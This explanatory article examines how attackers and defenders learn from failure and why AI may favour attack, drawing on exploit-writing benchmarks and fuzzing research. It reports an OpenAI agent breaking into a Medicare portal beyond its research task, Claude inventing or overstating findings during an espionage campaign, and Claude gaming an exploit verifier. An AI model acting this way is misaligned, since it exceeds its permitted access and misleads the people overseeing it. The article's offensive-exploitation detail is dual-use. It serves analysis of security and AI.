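# Observability of failure for attackers and defenders using AI

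## What each side learns when it fails

In computer security, observability of failure is how well someone can tell that their attempt has failed. It differs between attackers and defenders, and some security officials cite this difference as one reason they expect artificial intelligence (AI) to help attackers more than defenders.

An exploit is code or input that uses a flaw in a program to make the program do something its owner never intended. When an attacker's exploit fails to run, the target may return an error or drop the connection, so within seconds the attacker knows to change something and try again. When an intruder gets into a company's network and the monitoring software raises no alert (a message telling staff that an event in the records looks malicious), the defence has failed, but the staff see exactly what they would see if there had been no intrusion. This missed detection,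 or false negative, teaches the defender nothing on its own.

In June 2026, an AI agent made one failed and one successful attempt to get into Australian government systems. An AI agent is a language model (a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to produce text and code) that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's internal agents, whose task was to research medical spending, tried to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare at around four or five in the morning of 19 June. It failed, turned to a Medicare statistics portal instead, and got in. OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that the agent had been able to create a small test file on the server and read it back, which is a clear sign of success for an intruder.

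Services Australia began investigating after that message from OpenAI, which arrived by email on 10 September. Staff first read it on the 11th, twelve weeks after the event. OpenAI hadn't known at the time either. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. This was not a criminal attack, and the agency's monitoring may have raised an alert in June that nobody followed up. But the agent could check its own result immediately, while the people responsible for the server only began investigating weeks later.

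### Four parts of the signal

Observability of failure has four parts: whether a party receives a signal that it failed, how soon the signal arrives, how accurate it is, and what the party gives up to get it. We separate them because a party can do well on some and poorly on others.

A missed detection gives the defender no signal to learn from. When a signal does arrive, delay makes it harder to use. Someone who hears about a failure at once can usually trace it to the last thing they changed, but someone who hears in September about one in June has to reconstruct which detection rules were running then, if the records still exist.

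Feedback on an attempt can also be ambiguous or wrong. An error message might mean that the flaw isn't there, that the exploit was nearly right, or that the network failed briefly. A verifier (software testers call it an oracle) is any check that shows whether an attempt succeeded. Verifiers sometimes report a success that didn't happen or miss one that did. The first mistake is called a false positive, a term defenders also use for an alert on a harmless event.

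Each attempt takes computing time or staff hours. For an attacker, exposure may be a bigger concern, because the defender might be watching a live target. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a Georgetown University review of the arguments on both sides, qualifies the usual claim that attackers can tolerate failure. A failed attempt does them little harm unless it alerts the defender and reveals their techniques or their infrastructure (the servers and accounts they work from) in a way that makes the next campaign harder.

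The table shows what each party typically learns from the attack itself, before any later investigation.

| What happened | What the attacker learns | What the defender learns |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds, no alert | That it worked, often at once | Nothing |
| Attack succeeds, alert raised | That it worked, but perhaps not that anyone noticed | That someone is inside, and that the detection did its job |
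| Attack fails, defender notices | That it failed, but perhaps not why, or that anyone noticed | That someone tried, and something of how |
| Attack fails, defender doesn't notice | That it failed | Nothing, not even that a protection held |

The word "nothing" appears twice in the defender's column, and both cases look the same as a night when nobody attacked. The defender therefore needs another source of information to tell whether silence is good or bad news.

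Attackers usually learn more from failure than defenders do. They mostly find out whether an attempt worked, but often don't learn whether anybody saw it. When an attack fails and the defender notices, the defender can learn more than the attacker, such as a technique or server address that the attacker may keep using without realising it has become a liability.

### Three arguments that get mixed up with it

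People debating attack and defence often cite several asymmetries together. Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. Three of the eighteen could be confused with the asymmetry in observability.

The argument that an attacker needs only one success concerns how many wins each side needs, whereas observability concerns whether each side knows which attempts were wins. Lohn illustrates the argument with a weak attacking agent that knows a thousand techniques and a strong defending agent that has found and blocked a million. If even one of the thousand is not among the million, the weaker agent gets in. Lohn also points out that the argument fails if the stronger agent's list contains everything on the weaker one's. An attacker who makes a thousand attempts and never hears back may well have a way into some network but be unable to use it. A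 defender who has to win every time, but who learns of each loss within a minute, can often throw the intruder out before much happens. The one-success rule also has limits unrelated to information. An attacker who wants to stay inside a network may have to get back in each time the defender finds and expels them.

Another is that errors do more harm to defenders. Defenders have to keep their systems running, and Lohn gives the example of a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike that grounded airlines. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, similarly argues that attackers face less downside than defenders when AI's technical weaknesses cause failures. This is probably true, but the CrowdStrike failure was obvious within hours, whereas a missed intrusion can do no harm for months and go unnoticed the whole time. Caution before acting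 can help defenders avoid damaging errors, but they have to search for the intrusions they missed.

The remaining argument in the defender's favour is that they know the terrain better. Defenders choose the software, set the permissions and decide what to record, and Lohn notes that they can observe almost anything on their networks, though not everything at once. But Rob Joyce, when he was head of the US National Security Agency's offensive cyber team, said that his people put in the time to know a network "better than the people who designed it". Even a defender who knows the network better may not know what has just happened on it. A company can hold a complete record of an intrusion and still be unaware of it, because no rule or person picked those lines out from the millions of others. Lohn adds that defenders often cut their data down to keep it manageable and lose some useful data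 as a result.

### One example against every case

Part of the difference is logical, and better tools won't remove it. An attacker only has to show that there is a way in, and one working example proves it. A defender has to show that there is no way in, or that nothing got past the monitoring last month, and no number of nights without an alert can prove either.

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, describes this contrast in academic papers about attacks on AI systems. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, but reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and datasets, and against attackers who adapt to it. Zhang thinks this helps explain why the literature leans towards attack. The works cited by 16 review articles include 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers. That lean is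 fairly mild, and it concerns what researchers publish, which is quite different from what happens on a company's network.

Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. A break-in can therefore refute the claim that a set of protections is enough, but no observation can refute the claim that a particular protection is necessary. If somebody drops the protection and nothing bad happens, a believer can always answer that the attack hasn't come yet. In an IEEE interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*, Herley says that people overlook this consequence. Besides having trouble learning from their failures, defenders have a hard time finding out which of their precautions are useless, so the precautions pile up.

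Herley's point explains why a defender can never be certain that no intrusion has occurred, but not why a particular intrusion went unseen. "Someone broke into the portal on 19 June" is also an existential claim, and a defender could in principle have observed the break-in that morning. Whether a defender notices depends on sensors, rules and staff time, all of which can improve. Lohn also allows that defenders may be able to make some systems provably secure. A mathematical proof supports a universal claim without waiting for attacks, at least for the properties it covers and under its assumptions.

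### From unseen operations to success signals

Anderson gave an early version of this idea in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), which argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology does. He imagined the head of a US intelligence agency who has a new exploit for Windows 2000. Reporting it to Microsoft would protect 250 million Americans, while keeping quiet would let the agency run operations against 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. Anderson argued that the agency would get credit for its own successful operations, while successful foreign operations against American targets would probably "remain unknown to your superiors".

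The invisible failure here does harm by changing people's incentives. Successful attacks go on somebody's record but failed defences don't, so money and talent drift towards attack. Anderson doesn't address whether defenders could learn to do better if they wanted to.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, addresses that question more directly in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), a September post by Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture. The post starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. As Martin reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), Chismon then argues that attackers have a clear measure of success, because the exploit works or the malicious software contacts its operator.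 Automated tools handle such unambiguous signals well, but defensive work "doesn't always have a clear success state". Chismon is also cautious because of the danger of letting software act unattended on live systems.

The "always" in Chismon's phrase matters because some defensive work has a clear success state. After repairing a program, for example, defenders can check whether the exploit still works. Martin also mentions that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June 2026, while nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. This counts somewhat against the idea that AI was already helping attackers more than defenders, but it's weaker evidence than it looks because attacks that nobody noticed aren't counted.

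### The argument in four steps

Put together with a claim from AI research, these remarks make an argument:

1. Attackers can cheaply check whether their attempts worked.
2. Defenders can't see the attacks that their detection misses.
3. AI gains most on tasks where a cheap and reliable check on the result exists.
4. So automation helps attack more than it helps defence.

The best-known version of the claim about AI is in a blog post by the AI researcher Jason Wei. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the results are to check. Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many can be checked at once, the result of the check closely tracks real quality, and solutions are easy to rank from worse to better. The first four correspond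 to parts of observability. Fast checking means a short delay, checking in bulk keeps the cost down, and agreement on what is good and close tracking of quality both concern accuracy. Ranking has no counterpart in the four parts, and an attacker may well lack it, because there may be no way to tell how close a failed exploit came to running.

Wei's reason is that a neural network learns most when it can take many steps and get a lot of signal from each. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, gives similar conditions in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces: the environment has to allow a fresh start, permit many attempts, and reward the good ones. Both are describing training, but a finished agent gets some of the same benefit when it can try, check and retry on a single problem. Wei's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves solutions by guessing and checking, where it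 doesn't matter if the method fits only the problem at hand. Similarly, an attacker who wants one way into one target doesn't need a method that works on others.

Wei supports the "law" with the record of AI benchmarks, most of which are easy to check and had been solved by the time of the post. But Wei also says that benchmarks that are hard to check would struggle to become popular. The record therefore comes from a rather selected set of tasks, which makes it unclear how far to trust the "law".

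People who expect AI to favour the defence tend to dispute that attackers lose little when they learn from a failed attempt. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that an AI attack at machine speed is almost certain to alert the victim, and that automation adds uncertainty when the attacker wants something specific from a particular system. On this view, when an attacker learns quickly from an attempt, so does the defender. Lohn's review also gives reasons to doubt that defenders will remain unable to see their own failures. It describes cyber as a field where useful data is easy to generate through ordinary operations, experiments or AI systems playing against each other, and a defender who stages an attack knows in advance what there is to detect.

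The conclusion may not follow even if the premises are true, because the premise about defenders covers only detection, which is one part of defence. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a post by the UK AI Security Institute and the NCSC, lists hardening systems as a use of AI alongside better threat detection. A defender who looks for flaws in a program before release can run much the same check as an attacker would, on a private copy where nobody is watching and failure carries no penalty. If enough of defence is like this, AI's strength at checkable tasks helps both sides, and the balance depends on how much of the defender's work is still detecting intruders.

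## How attackers check whether an attempt worked

The argument's first premise is that attackers can easily check whether their attempts worked. This is true of some kinds of attack and doubtful for others, and it holds best for writing exploits. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) predicts that this work will soon depend much more on how much computing an organisation can buy than on how many hackers it employs. Heelan, a security researcher, gives two conditions for a task to change in this way. An AI agent must be able to search for a solution without human help, which takes suitable tools and enough ability to make sensible use of what it finds. It also needs a way to verify its solutions accurately, quickly and without human involvement.

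An accurate check matters more as the number of attempts grows. Suppose one attempt in a thousand works and the check wrongly passes one failure in a hundred. A thousand attempts would produce about ten false successes for each real one, and somebody would have to sort through them. Missing a real success does less damage, since the agent may well find another.

An automated check that takes ten seconds can run more than 8,000 times a day on one machine. A person who needs ten minutes per result can check about fifty in a working day, however many agents are running. Having a person check the results can therefore undo most of the gain from automating everything else.

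### Forty exploits for a small program

Heelan's January 2026 experiment met both conditions. Heelan built agents on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and gave them a flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. One of Heelan's agents had discovered the flaw, and nobody had published an exploit for it, so the agents had none to copy. Across six scenarios with different protections enabled and different goals, the agents wrote more than 40 different working exploits. GPT-5.2 solved every scenario and Opus 4.5 solved four.

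Heelan ran each agent ten times, with a limit of 30 million tokens per run (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). A run that used all 30 million cost about $30 with Opus 4.5, and most challenges took less than an hour. The hardest one took just over three hours and 50 million tokens with GPT-5.2, which cost about $50. Heelan ran four agents on it in parallel, so the true cost was closer to $150.

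Heelan's software checked an exploit without anyone having to read or understand it. It ran the exploit and then tried to do something that the QuickJS interpreter normally prevents. In some scenarios, the exploit had to start another program, which the software then told to open a network connection. QuickJS could neither start programs nor open connections in that setup, so if a connection arrived, the exploit had worked.

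Heelan cautions that success against QuickJS doesn't prove that the same agents would succeed against a browser, because the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox have about ten times as much code and are at least ten times as complex. Heelan also notes that the agents exploited known gaps in the protections, as human exploit writers usually do, although they combined those gaps in a new way.

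The experiment is also limited because Heelan never took the verifier away. It shows that agents can search well with a good check, but not how much worse they would do without one. Bug reports offer a rough comparison. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, a 2026 blog post, says that in 2025 people mostly asked a model to read a file and describe its flaws, which flooded software projects with reports that nobody could reproduce. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes the same problem for maintainers, who had to do the work of finding out that a report was wrong when generating a plausible one took little effort. In the newer workflows, agents run the program and test each suspicion before passing it on. Reports have become much better, but so have the models, and it's hard to say how much of the improvement came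 from the checks.

### What changed with larger targets

In March 2026 Anthropic reported on several hundred runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox. To pass, an exploit had to read and write files on the target machine, which web code shouldn't be able to do. The runs cost about $4,000, and two succeeded. A month later, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, repeated the test with a newer model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, and got 181 working exploits. Anthropic's system card (a report on a model's testing) for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, reports 245 successes in 250 attempts.

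All three tests left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage from such flaws, and used much the same check. Opus 4.6 had an easy and reliable way to tell whether an attempt had succeeded, but most of its attempts failed. A good verifier makes automated search possible, but the model still has to be capable enough to find a solution that passes.

Heelan's caveat about size mostly no longer applies. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested agents on 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with its normal protections switched on. Mythos Preview, the model in Carlini's test, gained full control of the engine for 18 of them. The only publicly available model to do so was GPT-5.5, for one flaw and only when running in OpenAI's own agent software. Mythos 5.1 later gained full control in 222 of 410 runs on the same flaws. However, the agents were given the patch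 for each flaw, which shows where the mistake is. Heelan's other caveat still applies. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5.1 system card that it had yet to see novel offensive capability.

Protections still reduce how often attacks succeed. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks built from real flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). With standard protections off and two hours per task, Mythos Preview solved 157 and GPT-5.5 solved 120. When the researchers repeated the solved tasks with the protections on, those totals fell to 45 and 21, even though the agents could check their work just as well as before.

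In ExploitGym, an agent proves success by submitting a secret that it can reach only by running code it shouldn't be able to run. A separate AI judge then decides whether the agent used the flaw it was given. Mythos Preview captured 226 secrets and GPT-5.5 captured 210, but a good share of their break-ins went through some other flaw. The researchers didn't count those as successes because they wanted to measure work on particular flaws, though a real attacker would count them.

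### Learning from partial success

If a check returns only yes or no, the agent has to guess what to change. Failed exploits usually provide more information than that. An error message may show which step went wrong, and a partial effect, such as reading a few bytes that should be inaccessible, can be the starting point for the next attempt.

Wang and colleagues trace one such case, in which GPT-5.4 worked on a V8 flaw. The example input it received crashed only a debugging version of V8 and caused a harmless error in the normal version. The agent worked out which feature of the input mattered and changed it until V8 read memory outside its proper bounds, which the agent confirmed by looking at the neighbouring memory. It then tried and failed to read the secret file directly from the remote target, so it used its access to memory to gain more control and eventually ran the code that fetched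 the secret. With the usual protections back on, GPT-5.4 couldn't complete the attack.

Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench makes this kind of progress explicit by dividing exploitation into 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses, and checking each one automatically. An agent can submit work any number of times. The benchmark reports which capabilities the agent has demonstrated but doesn't explain its failures. Successes from separate submissions add up, so the agent can develop the parts of an exploit one at a time.

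This partly gives attackers the property on Wei's list that they seemed likely to lack, a way to rank solutions from worse to better. But researchers built ExploitBench's ladder, and an attacker would have to build something similar or watch for the same steps in a debugger. Attackers don't need to do this with smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, because they can rank attempts by how much money each one takes. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, scored agents by how much money they could take from such contracts in a simulation. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 flaws in the test and took about $35 million.

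Wang and colleagues note that an attacker gets very little feedback after a crash in the Linux kernel. Mythos Preview solved 12 of the 193 kernel tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 22. Poor feedback is only one of several likely reasons for these low solve rates, because kernel exploits also depend on timing and on a memory layout that other programs keep changing.

An attacker who keeps failing also can't tell whether success is possible. In the ExploitGym benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up early after deciding that a flaw wasn't exploitable. They may sometimes have been right, because not every task has a known exploit. But when the researchers gave Mythos Preview six hours per task instead of two, it was still finding new exploits late in the run. Defenders face the same uncertainty because they can't prove that there is no way in.

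### Using the check to train a model

The same check can help train a better model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. A verifier that can score exploits during a search can also score them during training. Lee and Brumley call the list of demonstrated capabilities the agent's "reward", although they use it to test models rather than train them.

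It is less clear how much this has contributed so far. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as a general-purpose model that wasn't trained specifically for cyber tasks. SecurityWeek reports that the company deliberately avoided training it on offensive work, and presents this as the reason Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them. Even so, Opus 5 succeeded in 131 of 250 attempts on the Firefox test, against 221 for Mythos 5, so keeping exploits out of training may slow a model's progress on them but evidently doesn't prevent it.

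Part of the explanation may be that ordinary programming is also easy to check, by running tests on the code, and some of what a model learns there carries over. In findings included in Anthropic's system card, the evaluation organisation METR judged Mythos 5.1 especially strong on tasks with clear measures of success, "where objective feedback is abundant", but still below expert level on open-ended research and conceptual argument. METR was testing AI research skills, not hacking, but the pattern roughly fits Wei's "law".

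### Phishing, theft and staying hidden

Writing an exploit is only one part of an attack. The table grades four tasks by the signal an attacker gets about whether an attempt worked. The grades are judgements based on how each task works, not measurements.

| Task | What the attacker can observe | How soon | How far it can be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit | Whether the forbidden action happens | Seconds or minutes | Very far, on a faithful copy of the target |
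| Phishing | A click, a reply or a password | Hours or days, if ever | Partly, since silence has many causes |
| Stealing valuable data | Files arriving | At once, but their value may emerge much later | Not far without someone who can judge the contents |
| Staying hidden | Access that still works | All the time | Hardly at all |

Exploit writing gets the best grade because the attacker can work in private on a copy of the target and retry without risk. A successful test shows that the exploit works on that copy. Cheng and colleagues point out that an attacker may get just one attempt in real use, so an unreliable exploit can pass in the laboratory and still fail against the real target.

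Phishing means sending messages that trick people into handing over passwords, money or access. *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first*, a blog post, argues that AI's unreliability hardly hurts attackers here, since they can ask for twenty versions of a message and keep only the best. Attackers can do this, but they are relying on their own judgment, before any victim has seen the message. Sending it gives them only partial information about whether it worked. If nobody replies, a filter may have blocked the message, or the recipient may have ignored it or reported it to the security team. An attacker who writes to thousands of people can compare versions by how many recipients click, but one who targets a single executive has almost nothing to compare.

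An attacker who steals data knows at once that the files have arrived but may not know whether they were worth taking. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how one group handled this. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. To confirm that an exploit worked, the agent waited for the target to send a message back, much as Heelan's software did. In the report's example of a database theft, Claude spent two to six hours extracting records and sorting them by their intelligence value. A person then spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take.

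People also approved the move to live exploitation, where an automatic check existed, so the lack of a verifier isn't the only reason they were involved. Some criminals have left more of the judgement to the model. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, describes an earlier extortion case in which Claude worked out which data to steal and how much money to demand. Success is probably easier to judge in extortion than in espionage, because the victim eventually pays or refuses. In September 2026 Reuters reported Anthropic's finding that in the misuse campaigns of the previous eight months, people often supervised the operations instead of carrying them out themselves. Attackers seem increasingly willing to leave such choices to the model, though that doesn't show that it chooses well.

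Attackers get the weakest signal about whether they have stayed hidden. If their access still works, the defender may not have noticed them or may be quietly watching. They usually find out for certain only when the defender removes them, and by then, as Heelan notes, their search may be permanently over.

### When the agent reports its own success

All of this assumes that something other than the agent decides whether an attempt worked, but in the 2025 espionage campaign the agent, Claude, sometimes decided this itself. Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and it presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to validate every result carefully, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

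The agent's two kinds of error, passwords that don't work and public documents reported as secret, need different checks. An attacker can test a password in seconds by logging in, although this leaves a trace on the target. Checking whether a document is secret requires knowing what is already public. *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first* treats invented results as tolerable for an attacker working at machine speed. This seems right for passwords but is less convincing for supposed secrets, because the attacker may have to do a fair amount of research to discover that the agent was wrong.

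Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, so its account doesn't show how much time the attackers lost to false reports. Newer models still make such reports. The system card for Mythos 5.1 says that in Anthropic's own research work the model often states guesses it could easily check as facts, exaggerates how complete its work is and fails to verify important claims. The same model wrote a working exploit in 98% of its attempts on the Firefox test, which did not rely on the model's own assessment of whether it had succeeded.

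An external check can also go wrong if the agent finds a way around it. In *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say they had to strengthen the verifier for the original Firefox test several times because Claude kept finding clever ways to pass without producing a real exploit. Lee and Brumley guard against the same behaviour by hiding a new random value in memory for each check and running the exploit several times with the memory arranged differently, so that printing an expected answer or reusing an old address doesn't work. Both teams had expert researchers who could inspect what the agents had done. An attacker with a carelessly written check could end up with exploits that pass it but do nothing on a real target.

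## Fuzzing and the bugs that testing does not find

Writing an exploit starts with finding a flaw, and attackers and software makers search for flaws with much the same tools. The best established is fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes or other faults.

A typical fuzzer starts with a few ordinary inputs, such as image files for a program that opens images. It picks one, changes it at random and runs the program on the result. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input for a person to investigate. If the program instead runs code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds the new input to its collection and can change it again later. It repeats this process, often more than a thousand times a second. Keeping the inputs that reach new code lets the fuzzer get deeper into the program than random data would.

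In fuzzing, attackers mostly lose their advantage in observability, because a software maker running a fuzzer gets the same crash signal just as quickly. The maker can also start before release, usually with access to the source code. By 2020, Google had used fuzzing on more than 25,000 machines to find about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in open-source projects.

When a fuzzer stops finding crashes, though, neither side knows how many bugs remain. This matters less to an attacker, who may need only one, than to a maker deciding whether a product is safe to release. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, describes meeting a company whose fuzzer was part of the security certification for medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much risk was acceptable. Individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

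A lack of bug reports from a fuzzer is also only as informative as the fuzzer's verifier. Developers often build programs with extra checks that report improper memory use even when the program would have kept running. But Böhme points out that a fuzzer may trigger a flaw that gives an ordinary user an administrator's powers and not detect it, because nothing crashed.

### Why each new bug costs more

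In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on nearly 300 open-source programs for a total of more than four years of processor time. They found that doubling the number of machines finds the same bugs in half the time, but that each additional bug found in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines again, perhaps doubling it.

Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by recording when each discovery happened and dividing that time by the number of machines, so a bug that took 64 minutes on one machine counted as taking one minute on 64. The first conclusion therefore comes almost directly from the method. The second depends on their observation that discoveries kept arriving, but at ever longer intervals. They also assumed that machines share their useful inputs instantly and without overhead, so finding an extra bug should take more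 machines in practice than the simulation suggests.

Most of the evidence concerns how much code the fuzzers reached. Böhme and Falk could count vulnerabilities directly in only one set of 25 programs, each with a known vulnerability. The pattern also wasn't perfectly regular. On libxml2, a widely used software library, AFL's progress unexpectedly sped up partway through a three-month run, so even a long stretch with little progress can be misleading.

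This pattern probably arises because some bugs are much easier to trigger than others. Suppose one input in a thousand triggers the easiest bug, one in two thousand the next, one in four thousand the third, and so on. Each doubling of the number of inputs then exposes about one more bug, so finding ten more takes about a thousand times as many inputs.

Böhme and Falk use an imaginary case to illustrate how much more computing it takes to find new bugs. Google's fuzzers, running on 25,000 machines, have stopped finding bugs, so Google runs them for a month on 100 times as many machines, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. Böhme and Falk say that an attacker who then uses twice as many machines as Google has at most about a 15% chance of finding a new critical bug.

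They don't show how they got 15%, and it seems too low. If multiplying the machines by 100 yields five bugs, then on a plain reading of their law, doubling them yields 5 × log 2 / log 100, or about 0.75 bugs on average, so the chance of finding at least one is roughly 50%. The 15% matches log 2 / log 100 without the factor of five, which would be right if the hundredfold increase had yielded only one bug.

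Even with the higher figure, the law favors a software maker who fuzzes first and fixes the bugs it finds. Most of the bugs that an attacker could find with the same fuzzer and fewer machines will already be fixed, and an attacker with more machines will need much more computing power to find each new one.

That advantage depends on both sides using the same fuzzer. When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners for comments, security researcher Cornelius Aschermann replied that the difficulty of finding a bug isn't fixed. For example, a fuzzer that knows the grammar of a program's input can reach more code with a fraction of the computing power. A better tool can make hard bugs easier to find, which benefits whichever side has it first.

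### Estimating the risk that remains

Fuzzing can give an estimate of how likely the next input is to reveal something new, though it can't show that no bugs remain. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) borrowed the method, called Good-Turing estimation, from ecologists, who have a similar problem when they want to know how many insect species a rainforest survey missed.

Suppose a fuzzer has run n inputs and each one produced a single behaviour, such as a path through the code. If any one of these inputs had come last, it would have shown something new only if no other input produced the same behaviour. Statisticians call a behaviour that appears exactly once in the run a singleton. If there are f₁ singletons, then f₁ of the n inputs would have shown something new had they come last. When all inputs come from the same random process, their order doesn't matter, so the chance that the last input shows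 something new is about f₁/n. The chance is almost the same for the next input.

The algebra gives the same answer. If behaviour i has probability pᵢ on each input, the expected number of singletons is the sum of n·pᵢ·(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all behaviours. Dividing by n gives the sum of pᵢ·(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is exactly the chance that input n shows a behaviour that the first n − 1 inputs didn't. For the next input, the exponent is n instead of n − 1, so the true chance is slightly smaller and the estimate is slightly too high on average.

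If a fuzzer has run 10 million inputs and seen 20 behaviours exactly once each, the estimated chance that the next input shows something new is 20 in 10 million, or 2 in a million. That chance falls as the search goes on, so another million inputs, about 17 minutes of fuzzing at a thousand inputs a second, should reveal about two new behaviours at most.

If fuzzing hasn't yet caused a crash, a crash would be a new behaviour, so the chance that the next input causes one can't be higher than the chance that it causes any new behaviour. This upper limit is the residual risk, the chance that further testing would find a fault not yet found. It isn't an estimate of bugs, because most new behaviours are harmless.

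The estimate is a ceiling only on average. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, simulated a program with 20 equally common bugs. After 25 reports, the estimated chance that the next report would show a new bug averaged 29%, compared with a true average of 28%. But the estimate was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of simulations after 25 reports, and in 89% after 100.

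The derivation also assumes that every input comes from the same random process. If someone replaces the fuzzer with a different one, behaviours that were almost impossible to reach may become common, and the old singletons can't be used to estimate how common. A fuzzer that keeps useful inputs also changes these probabilities as it runs. Once it finds an input that gets past a check in the program, it makes thousands of variations on that input, and everything behind the check becomes easier to reach than the earlier results implied.

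In practice this second problem may be tolerable. Böhme tested the estimate on six programs using AFL, which adapts in this way, for a total of 8.2 months. The errors were fairly small and shrank as the runs got longer. The counting also has to start again after a bug is fixed, because the new version may run code that the crash used to block.

The estimate's biggest limitation for security is that it describes whoever is doing the sampling. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas note that how often a fuzzer triggers a bug has little to do with how often people run into it. They would instead count reports from test users to estimate what share of the public will encounter an undiscovered bug. That is sensible for ordinary reliability, but an attacker will deliberately try things that users never do. Defenders also can't simply use the same formula to estimate missed intrusions, because intrusions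 aren't random samples.

Some flaws don't involve new code paths. A password check can follow the same path every time and still reveal part of the password through how long it takes. Baez, Frias and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory*, tried to predict the largest timing differences that further fuzzing would find. In one example, they predicted a maximum difference of 73 program instructions over the next 20,000 attempts, with a range of 48 to 99. The fuzzer found a difference of 96, which was within the range but well above the central prediction.

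### Anderson's attacker and defender

A defender can do far more testing than an attacker and still miss the bug that the attacker finds. Anderson argued this in 2001 using an imaginary attacker, Paddy, and an imaginary defender, Brian. In his example, a large program has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to show up. Paddy can do 1,000 hours of testing a year. Brian can do 10 million, because he has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from other governments.

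A million bugs that each appear once in a billion hours produce one bug per thousand hours of testing, so Paddy finds about one a year. Anderson says that Brian finds 100,000 bugs in the same year and has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's, but that would take 100 million hours of testing. Anderson gives Brian ten million hours, which is 1% of a billion, so Brian finds about 10,000 bugs and has a 1% chance of having found Paddy's.

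The correction makes Anderson's point stronger. Brian does 10,000 times as much testing as Paddy and still misses Paddy's bug 99 times out of 100. Anderson also says Brian will have found it after ten years, but with the stated hours, the chance by then is still below 10%.

The example depends heavily on all the bugs being equally hard to find, which doesn't fit the pattern that Böhme and Falk observed. Suppose instead that 1,000 of the million bugs are a thousand times easier to find than the rest. Paddy now finds about two bugs a year, one easy and one hard. Brian's 10 million hours find practically all the easy bugs but only 1% of the hard ones, so there is now about a 50% chance that he has found any given bug that Paddy finds. Fixing the easy bugs halves Paddy's rate of discovery, to about one hard bug a year.

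Anderson suggested some ways Brian could reduce his disadvantage. A single fix, such as a better compiler (the software that turns source code into a running program), might remove a whole class of bugs. Developers might also make the security-critical part of a system small enough to check thoroughly. If only 1% of bugs matter for security, Paddy needs about 100 helpers, but Anderson thought this changed little because their total effort is still far below Brian's.

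There may also be no fixed stock of bugs for Brian to work through. Spring (2023) argues in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* that the supply is in practice unlimited. The argument rests partly on Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program is free of a certain kind of flaw. Spring concludes that defenders should put more effort into patching quickly and building systems that can withstand an attack.

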